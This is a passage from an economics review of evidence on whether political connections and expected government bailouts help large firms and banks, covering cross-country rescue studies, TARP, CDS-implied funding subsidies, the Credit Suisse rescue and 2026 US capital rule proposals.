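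These authors disagree about whether protection favors large firms. Zingales worried about individual very large firms. Stigler found that politics often gives small firms more than their share, because they have votes and sympathy. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. A large firm that lobbies for industry-wide protection may therefore keep its small rivals alive too. It needs help they can't share, such as a bailout or a contract, to gain an advantage over them.

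Costly rules can also give large firms an advantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes Sam Peltzman's later, milder version of Stigler's theory. Even rules that protect the public on balance can weaken competition, because large firms can bear the cost more easily. Peltzman's examples are the tests US regulators require for new drugs and the 2010 bank safety rules, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit.

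The authors also differ on the remedy. Dewatripont and Maskin's model suggests splitting funding among several sources. Baumol would change the rules to reward production more. Stigler thought it pointless to lecture regulators, who would behave differently only if their political support changed. Changing that support would do little to prevent a rescue by a well-meaning government when the firm's failure would do more damage than the rescue would cost.

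### The cost of protection and the loss of patrons

The weak point of this view is that protection also burdens firms. According to Stigler, an industry has to give political parties votes and resources, including campaign money and jobs for party workers. It also has to put up with official delays and with outsiders who want something in return. Railroads, for example, could not freely abandon lines that lost money. A protected firm may therefore survive with higher costs than it otherwise would have had, and some firms will find that protection isn't worth the burden.

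If a political connection costs $1 million a year and adds profit equal to 0.5% of sales, it is worth having only for firms with sales above $200 million. If the firm's patron is in office only half the time but the firm pays every year, the threshold rises to $400 million. Economists have modeled Italian firms as facing a similar choice. A threshold like this would mean that many firms became large before they had any connections.

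Firms can also lose a patron suddenly. Akey and colleagues describe a study by Roberts of the unexpected death of US Senator Henry Jackson, a powerful member of the Armed Services Committee. Firms that operated in his home state or had contributed to his campaigns lost stock-market value. Large donors to the Republican Party lost value when Senator Jim Jeffords left the party and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Akey and colleagues also report that connections can reduce a firm's value during political upheaval or when politicians face close elections.

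These falls in value suggest that investors valued the ties, but they don't suggest that the firms needed them to survive. A firm may also be able to replace a lost patron by building ties with the other party. A firm that is too big to fail depends less on political ties, because its collapse would do the same damage whoever was in office.

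## Do governments rescue the large and connected, or the sound?

If a government rescues firms only to limit damage, it should favor large firms and, among those, the sounder ones, whereas one that does favors will rescue its friends whatever their size or condition. We can't tell which motive matters more from lists of famous rescues, because they leave out the similar firms that got nothing.

### Rescues in 35 countries

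Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, compared 450 politically connected listed companies in 35 countries with 450 similar listed companies that had no known ties. In most of the connected companies, a top officer or a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament. Giovanni Agnelli, for example, was an Italian senator and chaired the holding company of the Fiat group. The connected group also included companies whose top officers or large shareholders were relatives or known friends of politicians. Every tie had to exist by the start of 1997, before the rescues in the study.

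The study matched each connected company with an unconnected one of similar stock-market value, from the same country and industry where possible. For 81 companies, it had to accept a match from any country. The connected companies were still somewhat larger, with a median value of $520 million, compared with $407 million for the unconnected ones.

They then searched English-language news from 1997 to 2002 for cases where a government gave a troubled company money, cheap loans, guarantees or tax relief, or bought its shares or assets. Governments rescued 51 of the connected companies (11.3%) and 20 of their peers (4.4%).

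Faccio and colleagues conclude that governments rescued more of the connected companies even though connected companies and their peers ran into trouble about equally often. They base this on average profits, which differed between the two groups in only two of the six years. Connected companies did worse in one of those years and better in the other. Average profits are a rough guide to distress, though, since a few failing companies hardly move the average of several hundred.

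They controlled for other differences with a logit regression, which is similar to a survival regression but predicts the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The coefficient for a political connection was 0.805, which means that a connection multiplied the odds of a rescue by $e^{0.805}$, or 2.24. For a company with a 4.4% chance of rescue, a connection would raise that chance to about 9.3%.

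A company with ten times the stock-market value had odds of rescue about 2.27 times as high, so a political connection was associated with about the same increase in the odds as a tenfold increase in size. This calculation uses the paper's coefficient of 0.821 on the logarithm of stock-market value and assumes the logarithm is base 10. The paper does not give the base, but it is almost certainly 10, because the equation then predicts a rescue for a few percent of typical companies, close to the actual rate. With natural logarithms, it would predict a rescue for fewer than one in 1,000.

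The number of employees also predicted rescues, but larger companies tend to have more employees, and the regression could not separate the effect of company size from that of employment. Governments may have rescued large companies because those companies were important to the economy or because their workers vote.

Weak companies were more likely to be rescued. If a company's profits in 1996 were lower by 5% of its assets, its odds of a later rescue were about 36% higher, and companies with more debt also had higher odds. Sound companies rarely need a rescue, so this doesn't show that governments preferred weak ones. Formerly state-owned companies had more than five times the odds of others, although the sample had only 31 of them. A country's level of corruption made no clear difference.

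Most of the rescues took place in countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank. Governments there rescued 21.1% of connected companies and 7.4% of their peers, compared with 5.1% and 2.5% elsewhere. Faccio and colleagues describe the benefit to connected companies as disproportionate. After controls, their model predicts rescue rates of 18.8% and 9.2% in the borrowing countries, and 4.9% and 2.2% in the others. By these estimates, the gap in percentage points is much wider in the borrowing countries, but connected companies are about twice as likely as their peers to be rescued in both groups of countries. The loans, or the crises that led to them, seem to have raised the chances of rescue by a similar factor for connected companies and their peers.

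### Malaysia, missing news and small numbers

Malaysia accounts for 17 of the 51 rescued companies with connections and 3 of the 20 rescued peers. Without Malaysia, connected companies were still rescued twice as often as their peers (9.2% against 4.6%). If connections made no difference, chance would produce a link this strong about 1% of the time in a regression with few controls and about 9% of the time in one that also controls for profits, debt and fixed assets.

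Thailand and Indonesia were also at the center of the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Leaving them out as well reduces the count to 18 rescues among 310 connected companies and 10 among their peers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about how a few Asian governments behaved in a severe crisis than about rescues in general.

In Germany and India, governments rescued more unconnected companies than connected ones, but only by one company in each country. Australia's 100% rescue rate for connected companies is no better as evidence for the opposite pattern, since it is based on just two companies.

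The search found no rescues in 18 countries, including Japan, where 30 of the connected companies were based. English-language news may have missed some, but this would distort the comparison only if reporters were more likely to cover a rescue when a politician was involved. That bias should be strongest among small companies, since the rescue of a large one is news anyway, yet the gap between connected and unconnected companies was widest among the large ones. Faccio and colleagues also looked for the rescues in government reports and found similar shares of both groups, 38 of the 51 connected cases and 14 of the 20 others.

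Earlier books and papers supplied 96 of the connected companies, which account for 25 of the 51 rescues. Several of those works came out after the Asian crisis, so a rescue may have helped draw attention to a tie that would otherwise have stayed obscure. Companies with a politician as a top officer or large shareholder are easier to identify objectively, and governments rescued 7.5% of them, still about twice the 3.6% rate among their peers.

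### After the rescue

Two years after a rescue, connected companies were making average operating losses equal to 3.4% of their assets, while their unrescued peers were making profits of 2.8%. Rescued companies without connections were making small profits by then and did about as well as their peers. Between two years before the rescue and two years after it, debt rose from 38% to 52% of assets at the connected companies and fell from 31% to 26% at the unconnected ones.

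Only 15 unconnected companies had profit data for the second year, so a few unusual cases could have changed their average. But the two groups had not differed clearly in the two years before their rescues, which makes it less likely that the connected companies were worse from the start.

Lenders may have kept lending to connected companies because they expected another rescue, which would fit the idea of a soft budget constraint. Of the 71 rescued companies, 18 were rescued more than once. The study tracked profits and debt rather than closures, so it doesn't show how much longer the rescued companies lasted.

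### The US bank rescue of 2008

Faccio and colleagues could not see which companies had asked for help. More is known about which ones sought it from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the US Congress created in October 2008. TARP also paid for the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, but its largest part, the Capital Purchase Program, put $205 billion into 707 banks. In return, the government received preferred shares paying a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. If a bank was publicly traded, the government also received the right to buy its ordinary shares. Banks sent a two-page application to their regulator, and the Treasury made the final decision.

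Regulators did not publish the applications, so Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, used company filings, press releases and phone calls to identify the applicants among 537 of the 600 eligible banks with traded shares. They left out eight of the largest banks, which the government might have funded regardless. Of the remaining 529, 424 applied and 337 of those won approval.

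Political connections did not clearly affect which banks applied, but they predicted which were approved. After controls for size and financial condition, banks with a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved. The advantage was 6.3 points for banks headquartered in the district of a House member who sat on one of two key finance subcommittees. Banks that spent more on lobbying or campaign contributions, relative to their size, were also more likely to be approved.

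Duchin and Sosyura also combined the four kinds of connection into one index, which can be compared with size and soundness in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely banks differ on a trait.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Size (logarithm of stock-market value) | +16.9 |
| Earnings relative to assets | +9.0 |
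| Index of political connections | +7.1 |

The government therefore favored large banks, profitable banks and connected banks, in that order. Favoring profitable banks fits the program's stated aim of supporting banks that could survive. The index is a rough measure of influence that omits private friendships, for instance, so the true effect of connections may be larger than 7.1 points.

OneUnited, a bank in Boston, hardly fits the stated aim. By the fall of 2008, it had run out of capital, and its regulator had ordered it to stop poor lending practices and abuses of executive pay. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts congressman who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged adding a provision to the TARP law to help the bank. OneUnited received about $12 million that December, then missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010.

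Connections may also have affected how much banks received and when. Blau, Brough and Thomas (2013), in *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks*, found that politically active banks were more likely to get TARP money, got more of it and got it sooner, which matters because a few weeks can decide whether a bank survives a panic. But the first payments went to some of the country's largest banks, which also tend to lobby, so part of the difference in timing may have been due to size.

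### Were connected banks more important or better understood?

Connections may have predicted approval only because connected banks were more important to the financial system. To test this, Duchin and Sosyura dropped another 21 of the largest banks, and they compared connected and unconnected banks in the same state whose assets differed by no more than 10%. They also controlled for an estimate of how much a bank's distress could increase losses across the whole financial sector. Connections still predicted approval after this control, as did the estimate itself.

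Duchin and Sosyura found that connections that were useless for getting TARP money did not clearly predict approval. They tested recently lapsed ties to regulators and House members, lobbying of unrelated agencies, and donations to candidates who challenged sitting members of Congress in 2008 and lost. If connected banks were approved because they were better run in ways that don't appear in their accounts, these connections should have predicted approval almost as well as useful ones.

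*Central Bank Intervention and the Role of Political Connections* (Blau, 2013) found that banks that lobbied were 10–17% more likely to get emergency loans from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) during the crisis, after controls for size and risk. This was so even though the Federal Reserve is meant to be independent of politics and auctioned many of the loans. Only five banks in the sample had lobbied the Federal Reserve itself in the previous ten years, and the result held without them.

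If connections predicted loans even where officials had little room for favors, those connections may partly reflect some other trait of the banks. Blau suggests that connected banks may have been more willing to use government help, or may have taken more risks because they expected it. Willingness can't explain much of the TARP result, because connected banks were not clearly more likely to apply, but risk-taking is harder to rule out.

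Connected banks did worse than other recipients after the rescue, although the two groups had performed about equally well before it. An increase of one standard deviation in the index of connections went with a fall in stock returns, relative to the market, of about 1.1 percentage points a quarter. Profits fell as well. This is evidence against the explanation that officials knew more about connected banks and so were better able to pick the good ones, because those banks should then have done better than other recipients.

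These results cover only about 18 months after most of the payments. Duchin and Sosyura note that the rescues may have had social benefits, such as jobs or loans to particular communities, that returns do not measure. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials used inside knowledge to pick better banks. Information may instead have flowed from officials to banks. According to *Political connections and informed trading* (Akin and colleagues, 2019), insiders' share purchases at connected banks before TARP were associated with larger price rises when the banks' funding was announced. There was no such link at unconnected banks.

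Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, argues that none of the earlier TARP studies established a causal effect, since banks with risky loans may both lobby more and need more help. Because the election of November 4, 2008, took place before most banks received their money, Vukovic could use a regression discontinuity to compare firms whose favored politicians narrowly won with firms whose politicians narrowly lost. In races decided by less than one percentage point, a win raised the firm's bailout, as a share of its assets, by about 15%.

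That estimate uses only 56 pairs of firms and politicians. Excluding the money that the biggest banks received before the election leaves 34 pairs, and the effect is then either about 10% or too small to distinguish from zero, depending on the curve Vukovic fitted. The method also covers only firms that received TARP money, so it provides some evidence that connections increased the size of a rescue but cannot show whether they determined which firms were rescued.

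### Aid during the pandemic

The Paycheck Protection Program was the largest US program for businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. It provided nearly $800 billion in loans, which the government forgave if firms met conditions such as keeping their workers. Congress intended it for small businesses, and private banks handled the applications, so it is a better test of connections than of size.

*Whose Bailout Is It Anyway?* (Berger, Karakaplan and Roman, 2021) found that ties to a political party helped only the banks, while nonpartisan political ties helped only the small businesses. According to Washington University in St. Louis, a personal connection between the top managers of the borrower and the bank also raised the chance of approval by more than 7%. Borrowers with such ties were 10% more likely to return the money, and those with a past lending relationship were 24% more likely.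 Some of these borrowers may not have needed the money, although public criticism also pushed some larger companies to give loans back.

Temple University's Fox School of Business, in *Less than half of eligible public firms accepted COVID-19 relief loans*, reported that 41.8% of eligible public companies joined the program, compared with 87% of private ones. The public companies that borrowed tended to be smaller than the others, with less cash and more debt, at least partly because the others chose not to take part. One likely reason is that a large, healthy company risked its reputation by taking money it did not seem to need.

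There is less evidence on larger rescues during the pandemic. In 2020 the German government arranged a €9 billion rescue of the airline Lufthansa, while Flybe, a much smaller British airline, collapsed without the state loan it had asked for. A preference for large firms could explain both outcomes, but so could differences between the two governments or the two airlines. Akey and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Adelino and Dinç and a 2021 study by Duchin and Hackney as evidence that connections affect which nonfinancial firms get government help in hard times.

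### Size against connection

For US banks in 2008, size predicted rescue better than connections did. An increase of one standard deviation in size raised the chance of approval more than twice as much as the same increase in connections, even though the comparison leaves out eight of the largest banks.

In the 35-country data, a political connection raised the odds of a rescue about as much as a tenfold increase in size, so size is the better predictor only when companies differ in size by more than that. The median connected company in the largest quarter of the sample was 74 times as large as the one in the smallest quarter. According to the regression, this difference multiplies the odds of a rescue by about 4.6, roughly twice the effect of a connection.

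The raw counts suggest that size and connections also work together. Each row of the table covers about 112 connected companies and the same number of peers.

| Size of company | Connected companies rescued | Unconnected peers rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Largest quarter | 18 | 4 |
| Second quarter | 19 | 5 |
| Third quarter | 12 | 10 |
| Smallest quarter | 2 | 1 |

In the larger half of the sample, governments rescued 16% of connected companies and 4% of their unconnected peers. In the smaller half, they rescued 6% and 5%, respectively. Only companies that were both large and connected were rescued much more often than the others.

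These counts don't control for country. Many of the largest companies were probably in rich countries, where rescues were rarer, and this could hide some of the effect of size. The regression controls for a country's income, but it assumes that a connection multiplies the odds of rescue by the same factor for companies of every size, so it can't test whether the effect of a connection depends on size. If the pattern is real, weighing the damage from a failure against the cost of a rescue doesn't explain these rescues well, because a large company's failure should do about as much damage whether or not the company is politically connected.

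## How much cheaper do big banks borrow because a rescue is expected?

An implicit guarantee saves a bank money on its borrowing, but the bank's accounts do not show how much. Economists have to infer the saving from market prices, mostly the price of insurance against the bank's default.

### Credit default swaps and the pricing identity

A *credit default swap* (CDS) insures a lender against a borrower's default. The buyer pays the seller a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if there is a default. Traders quote spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. At a spread of 100 basis points, insuring $100 million of debt costs $1 million a year. A bank's spread is also a good guide to how much more interest it pays than a safe borrower, because its lenders want to be paid for the same risk that the seller takes on.

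If the seller breaks even on average, the fee equals the expected loss. A bailout that repays lenders in full leaves the seller nothing to cover, so

$$\text{spread} = q \times p \times L$$

Here $p$ is the yearly chance that the bank cannot pay its debts without help, $L$ is the share of their money that lenders lose in a default, and $q$ is the chance that no bailout comes.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of default each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it defaulted. If they expect no bailout, the spread is 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%, or 120 basis points. If they see a 30% chance of a bailout, $q$ is 0.7 and the spread falls to 0.7 × 120 = 84 basis points. On $200 billion of debt, the 36-basis-point difference saves the bank $720 million a year.

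The same bailout expectation saves a bank more when the bank is more likely to default. If the chance of default rose to 6% in a crisis, the saving would be $2.16 billion a year, and if it fell to 0.2% in a calm year, $72 million. A small saving in a calm year therefore doesn't mean that investors have stopped expecting bailouts.

Researchers cannot work out $q$ from the spread alone. A spread of 84 basis points fits a 2% chance of default with a 30% chance of a bailout, or a 1.4% chance of default with no chance of a bailout. They have to estimate default risk separately, and much of their disagreement comes from how they do it. The probabilities they get are implied by market prices. The implied chance of default is usually higher than the actual one because sellers charge extra for insurance that pays out in a crisis.

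### Rules meant to make lenders bear losses

According to *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020), lenders before 2008 were so sure of a rescue that they charged giant banks only about 10 basis points for one-year funding.

After the crisis, governments developed the *bail-in*, in which regulators turn part of a failing bank's debt into shares. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion in assets, funded by $60 billion from shareholders, $100 billion in bonds that regulators can convert, and $840 billion in deposits and other debt. It then loses $80 billion. The shareholders' money is gone, and the remaining $920 billion in assets cannot cover the $940 billion in debts. Regulators cancel the bonds and give the bondholders all the shares in the bank, whose assets now exceed its debts by $80 billion. The bondholders lose about $20 billion, while depositors and taxpayers lose nothing.

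The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US regulators the power to impose losses on a failing bank's lenders. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2014 and created a Single Resolution Board to plan for the failure of large banks in the euro area. Regulators also make the largest banks keep a minimum amount of debt that can absorb losses. In Europe, shareholders lose their money first, then holders of junior bonds, then senior lenders, and depositors last.

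If lenders were sure that governments would use these powers, $q$ would be 1 and the subsidy would disappear. But when a bank is about to fail, a government may still decide that the failure would do more damage than a bailout would cost. The interest rates lenders charge reflect which outcome they expect.

### Lower expectations in the United States

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied six large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, from 2001 to 2022. Regulators class all six as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. They estimated each bank's insolvency risk from its accounts and the prices of its debt, shares and share options. At the same insolvency risk, the banks paid about 170% more for wholesale debt (money from investors rather than ordinary deposits) after the 2008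 financial crisis than before it.

*Still too big to fail?* (American Economic Association, 2025) uses a model to estimate the chance of no bailout at about 5% before the crisis, around 10% just after it, and as much as 20% later. Investors still put the probability of a bailout at roughly 87% on average.

Lenders lose money only if there is no bailout. When the probability of a bailout fell from 95% to 87%, the probability of no bailout rose from 5% to 13%, making it 2.6 times as high. By the pricing identity, this raises the spread by 160%, close to the 170% rise in borrowing costs.

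The ratio between the chances of no bailout is probably more reliable than the levels. In the earlier draft that Duffie summarized in 2020, the chance of a bailout fell from 65% to about 20%, so the chance of no bailout rose from 35% to about 80%, a factor of about 2.3. The later ratio is similar, but the levels are very different, so it would be unwise to put much weight on the 87%.

Much of the argument that the largest US banks no longer have a government guarantee rests on two trends. The cost of insuring their debt rose from about 0.25% a year in 2007 to about 1% in 2022, while their capital more than tripled, from $297 billion to $997 billion, according to their trade group, the Financial Services Forum. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first, so the increase should have made the banks' debt cheaper to insure. The simplest explanation is that lenders now expect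 to lose more if one of these banks fails. The Forum has an interest in this conclusion, since its members would like regulators to believe that the guarantee is gone.

Another possibility is that investors in 2007 badly underestimated how risky the banks were, and that spreads were low because of complacency rather than faith in a bailout. This would not necessarily mislead Berndt and colleagues, because share and option prices would also have been too optimistic, making the default risk they estimated from those prices too low as well. It would be a problem mainly if lenders had been more complacent than shareholders.

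Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Falasconi inferred the chance of default from put options, which pay off when a bank's share price collapses, and combined it with the CDS spread to find the share of their money lenders expected to lose in a default. That share was about 10% before the crisis, about 40% in 2007–2009, about 30% for much of the 2010s, and still about 20% in 2020.

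Falasconi then used a model of bank borrowing to explain why spreads on unsecured debt were 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. Lower bailout expectations added 28 basis points, weaker finances added 18, and tighter regulation subtracted about 12. This breakdown depends on the model, but higher spreads together with a lower chance of default are hard to explain unless lenders expect larger losses.

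*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) found that before Dodd-Frank took effect, the spreads lenders charged rose less with risk at large US financial firms than at small ones or at large firms outside finance. After 2012, it found no such difference between large and small financial firms.

### A lasting discount in Europe

Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, compared the CDS spreads of 32 banks in 13 European countries from 2008 to 2024. They controlled for each bank's capital, bad loans, costs, profits, liquid assets, government bonds and junior debt, and for whether it was based in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal or Spain, where public finances had been weakest. Their regression predicts the logarithm of the spread, so the coefficient for a type of bank is the logarithm of $q$ for that type, relative to other banks.

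Before any controls, spreads for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) were about 47% lower than for other banks. Most of this gap disappeared once Deen and Dimitrov accounted for which of the five countries each bank was based in, and with all the controls G-SIBs had no measurable advantage. They had looked safer mainly because they were based in countries with safer governments.

By contrast, banks with assets above half of their home country's GDP had spreads 31.5% lower than comparable banks. Their coefficient was −0.378, which makes $q$ equal to $e^{-0.378}$, or 0.685. Their average spread was 75 basis points and would have been about 110 without the discount, so they saved about 35 basis points.

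The 31.5% measures only how much more support lenders expect for large banks than for smaller ones. If lenders also see a 20% chance of a bailout for smaller banks, the chance of no bailout for a large bank is 0.685 × 0.8, or 0.55, so its chance of a bailout is 45%. The 31.5% is therefore a lower bound on the chance of a bailout. Deen and Dimitrov call it an upper bound at one point, but their equations imply a lower bound.

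The estimate relies on a small number of banks. All 12 banks above the threshold are outside the five countries with weak finances, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing them with the seven smaller banks, four of them German, that are also outside those countries. If investors distrusted those four for reasons the controls miss, the discount would look larger than it is. The result also depends on the threshold. A cutoff of 47% of GDP, which fits the data best, gives a slightly larger discount. At 80%, which only four banks exceed, the discount is smaller and could be due to chance.

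A guarantee is worth less when the government behind it is less able to pay, and in some countries a bank can be too big to save. This fits one set of Deen and Dimitrov's coefficients, which imply that large banks had spreads about 28% lower than their peers when insuring their government's debt cost 22 basis points, the sample median. The advantage was only 13% at 69 basis points, and it disappeared at about 160.

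This may be why the discount was proportionally smallest during the crises of 2008–2013, when lenders had reason to doubt governments. It was larger after 2014, at about 39%, even though Europe had adopted its bail-in rules by then.

### How both findings can hold

| | Berndt and colleagues | Deen and Dimitrov |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Six US G-SIBs | 32 European banks |
| Years | 2001–2022 | 2008–2024 |
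| Comparison | The same banks before and after the crisis | Large and smaller banks in the same years |
| Main result | Debt costs up about 170% at equal risk | Spreads about 31.5% lower for banks that are large at home |

Berndt and colleagues find that the guarantee declined but did not disappear, and even after a large fall it could still be worth a lot. The European data begin in January 2008, when the crisis was already under way, so we cannot tell from them whether expectations of a bailout were even stronger a few years earlier.

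Reforms could also raise costs for every bank without narrowing the gap between large and small ones. Suppose the chance of no bailout doubled from 0.35 to 0.7 at large banks and from 0.5 to 1 at small ones. For the same risk, both groups would pay twice as much as before, but large banks would still pay 30% less than small ones.

The two studies also disagree less about G-SIBs than they seem to. In the US, the G-SIBs are also the banks that matter most to the domestic economy. In Europe, these can be different banks. Danske Bank is not a G-SIB, but its assets equal 128% of Danish GDP, compared with 32% of German GDP for Deutsche Bank, which is a G-SIB. If lenders care about how a failure would affect the country that would have to pay for the rescue, they should expect Danske to get more help than Deutsche Bank.

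Half of GDP is unlikely to be a general threshold, though. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had assets of only about 14% of US GDP in 2024, yet Berndt and colleagues find a high chance of a bailout for banks like it.

Researchers still disagree about whether the reforms made lenders less likely to expect a rescue. The US evidence suggests they did, at least in part. In Europe, the discount did not shrink after the reforms, perhaps because a large bank's rescue still depends mainly on its home government.

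### UBS and the rescue of Credit Suisse

Monnet, Niepelt and Taudien (2025), in *Pricing Liquidity Support*, estimated that the Swiss bank UBS saved at least $2.9 billion in 2022 because lenders expected government support. Its net profit that year was $7.2 billion. They used a standard model rather than a comparison with other banks. In the model, a bank fails when the value of its assets, which fluctuates at random, falls below what it owes its senior lenders. They calculated that a fair spread for UBS without support would have been 2.47%. The actual spread was 0.85%, so the subsidy was 1.62 percentage points on $180 billion of senior debt.

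Monnet and colleagues chose assumptions that should make the estimate too low. For example, they assumed that lenders would recover 77% of their money in a default, and they used the calmest period for the value of UBS's assets. They also left out deposits. Swiss deposit insurance could not cover all of UBS's depositors, so the guarantee may benefit them too. Including deposits raises the estimate to $11.6 billion.

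The true subsidy could still be less than $2.9 billion. If investors lose 23% in a default, a fair spread of 2.47% implies about a 10% chance of distress each year. If the true chance were 3.6%, the fair spread would equal the actual one, and the subsidy would be zero. Applying Deen and Dimitrov's 31.5% discount to UBS's spread gives a saving of only about $0.7 billion. Their discount leaves out any support that lenders also expect for smaller banks, which could explain part of the difference, but the choice of model probably matters more.

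Earlier estimates varied just as widely. Monnet and colleagues report that in 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated the subsidy to large Swiss banks in 2011–2012 at $50 billion using CDS spreads, but only $5–20 billion using credit ratings. A 2014 OECD study estimated it at just over 0.6% of Swiss GDP in 2012 and 2013. The Bank for International Settlements has collected 106 estimates from 19 studies of banks in several countries. About 60% are between 0 and 50 basis points, and the most common range is 20–30. Deen and Dimitrov's estimate of 35 basis points is therefore fairly typical, while the 162 for UBS is unusually high.

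In March 2023, Credit Suisse, a global systemically important bank, was failing as customers pulled their money out. The Swiss government passed emergency legislation to guarantee central bank loans to it and arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares, a small fraction of what their Credit Suisse shares had once been worth. Holders of one kind of junior bond lost about 16 billion francs. Senior lenders lost nothing, although Swiss rules would have let regulators impose losses on them.

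Lenders could learn from this that junior debt is risky, but that a government may still protect senior debt at a bank that is large relative to its home economy. Monnet and colleagues therefore assumed no subsidy on UBS's junior debt. The rescue also made the problem bigger by enlarging UBS, whose assets were worth 168% of Swiss GDP by 2024, the highest ratio in Deen and Dimitrov's sample.

Switzerland had proposed charging its systemically important banks a total of 70–210 million francs a year for the promise of emergency loans. Monnet and colleagues consider this far too little compared with the subsidy. They also doubt that harsh terms during a rescue would deter risk-taking, because by then the original shareholders have lost their money and the managers have probably lost their jobs. They prefer fees or stricter capital requirements that apply while the bank is still healthy.

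### Looser capital rules in the United States

US regulators already impose such a requirement, a capital surcharge on G-SIBs that rises with the damage their failure could do. The surcharge offsets some of the advantage of being large. In March 2026, regulators proposed relaxing it and other capital rules.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the surcharge formula would adjust automatically for inflation and economic growth, so a bank would not face a higher surcharge just because the economy had grown. The surcharge would move in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. It would also depend more on averages over the year, which would give banks less reason to shrink briefly each December.

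A Federal Reserve (2026) staff memo estimates that the surcharge proposal would lower the largest banks' requirements for top-quality capital by 3.8%, while another proposal would raise them by 1.4%. Including changes to the yearly stress tests, the total reduction is 4.8%, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. Requirements would fall by 5.2% for midsize banks and up to 7.8% for smaller ones, so the package does not favor the largest banks over their rivals. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against it, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

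The Federal Reserve finalized the stress-test changes in September 2026, again by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The changes include averaging each bank's results over two years. The capital proposals were not yet final on December 1, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the board expected to finish them shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

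A 4.8% cut is small compared with the growth in bank capital since 2008. An earlier rule on leverage may affect bailout expectations more. According to a November 2025 dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), that rule would lower the amount of long-term debt G-SIBs must keep by 16%, or $132 billion. Regulators would convert this debt in a bail-in. If a bank in the earlier example had issued too little of it, regulators would have to impose losses on depositors and other lenders or ask taxpayers for help. The dissent warned that an orderly resolution might then be impossible.

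By the pricing identity, less capital raises the chance of default, and less debt to convert may lower $q$. The spread could therefore rise or fall, but the subsidy would grow either way. There is little evidence so far on how lenders have reacted, because Berndt and colleagues' data end in 2022 and Deen and Dimitrov's end in 2024.

### Longer life, or more profit and risk?

A funding subsidy adds to a bank's profit, so by the cutoff rule it should keep weaker banks open. But unlike a fixed yearly payment, it grows when the bank borrows more or takes more risk. In the earlier example, a bank that raised its chance of default from 2% to 4% would double its saving to $1.44 billion a year. Lenders would charge it 168 basis points for that risk, instead of the 240 they would charge if they expected no rescue.

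Monnet and colleagues argue that underpriced debt leads banks to borrow too much and to take risks whose costs fall partly on society. The US evidence fits this. In Falasconi's model, banks borrow less when a bailout becomes less likely, and are therefore less likely to default. The extra return that banks demanded for holding risky assets also rose after 2010. Lower bailout expectations explain about half of that rise, and tighter regulation explains most of the rest. Duffie links the smaller subsidy to the end of rapid balance-sheet growth at the largest US banks.

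Whether the guarantee lengthens a bank's life therefore depends on how much extra risk the bank takes. If a bailout always kept a bank in business, its yearly chance of exit would be its chance of default multiplied by the chance that it was not bailed out. For a cautious bank with no guarantee and a 2% chance of default, that would be 2%. If a bank had a 30% chance of a bailout and let its chance of default rise to 3%, its chance of exit would be 2.1%, so the guarantee would not have helped it survive. With an 87% chance of a bailout, however, its chance of default could rise to about 15% before it became as likely to exit as the cautious bank.

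These sums overstate how well a bank is protected, because the guarantee covers its lenders and not the bank itself. Credit Suisse's senior lenders took no losses in its rescue, but the bank did not survive as an independent firm. Studies of spreads measure the losses lenders expect, not how long banks last. They are good evidence that expected bailouts raise profits and encourage risk, but weaker evidence that expected bailouts help banks survive.

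Banks seem to have thought that size was worth paying for. Brewer and Jagtiani (2013), in the *Journal of Financial Services Research*, studied US bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. Buyers paid more for mergers that would lift them above the sizes investors commonly associated with a guarantee. In eight deals that took the buyer past $100 billion in assets, the extra payments came to at least $15 billion, or almost $2 billion per deal. Share and bond prices also responded positively to these mergers.

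The buyers may have paid so much for other reasons, such as expected cost savings or managers who wanted to run a bigger bank. But bondholders gain little from higher profits and a lot from a lower chance of loss, so their reaction fits an expected guarantee. It also fits diversification, which would make the bank safer for them too. If the extra payments did reflect expected bailouts, much of the bailouts' value went to the shareholders of the banks that were sold. Those banks were absorbed by their buyers, so the pursuit of a guarantee would have ended some banks' independence sooner, even if it helped other banks survive longer.

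## Do political connections and public contracts lengthen a firm's life?

Governments rarely rescue firms, and few firms outside banking can borrow cheaply from lenders who expect a rescue. Many more firms employ a local politician or sell to the state. Economists have used detailed Italian records of both kinds of tie to study how often such firms close.

### Politicians on the payroll

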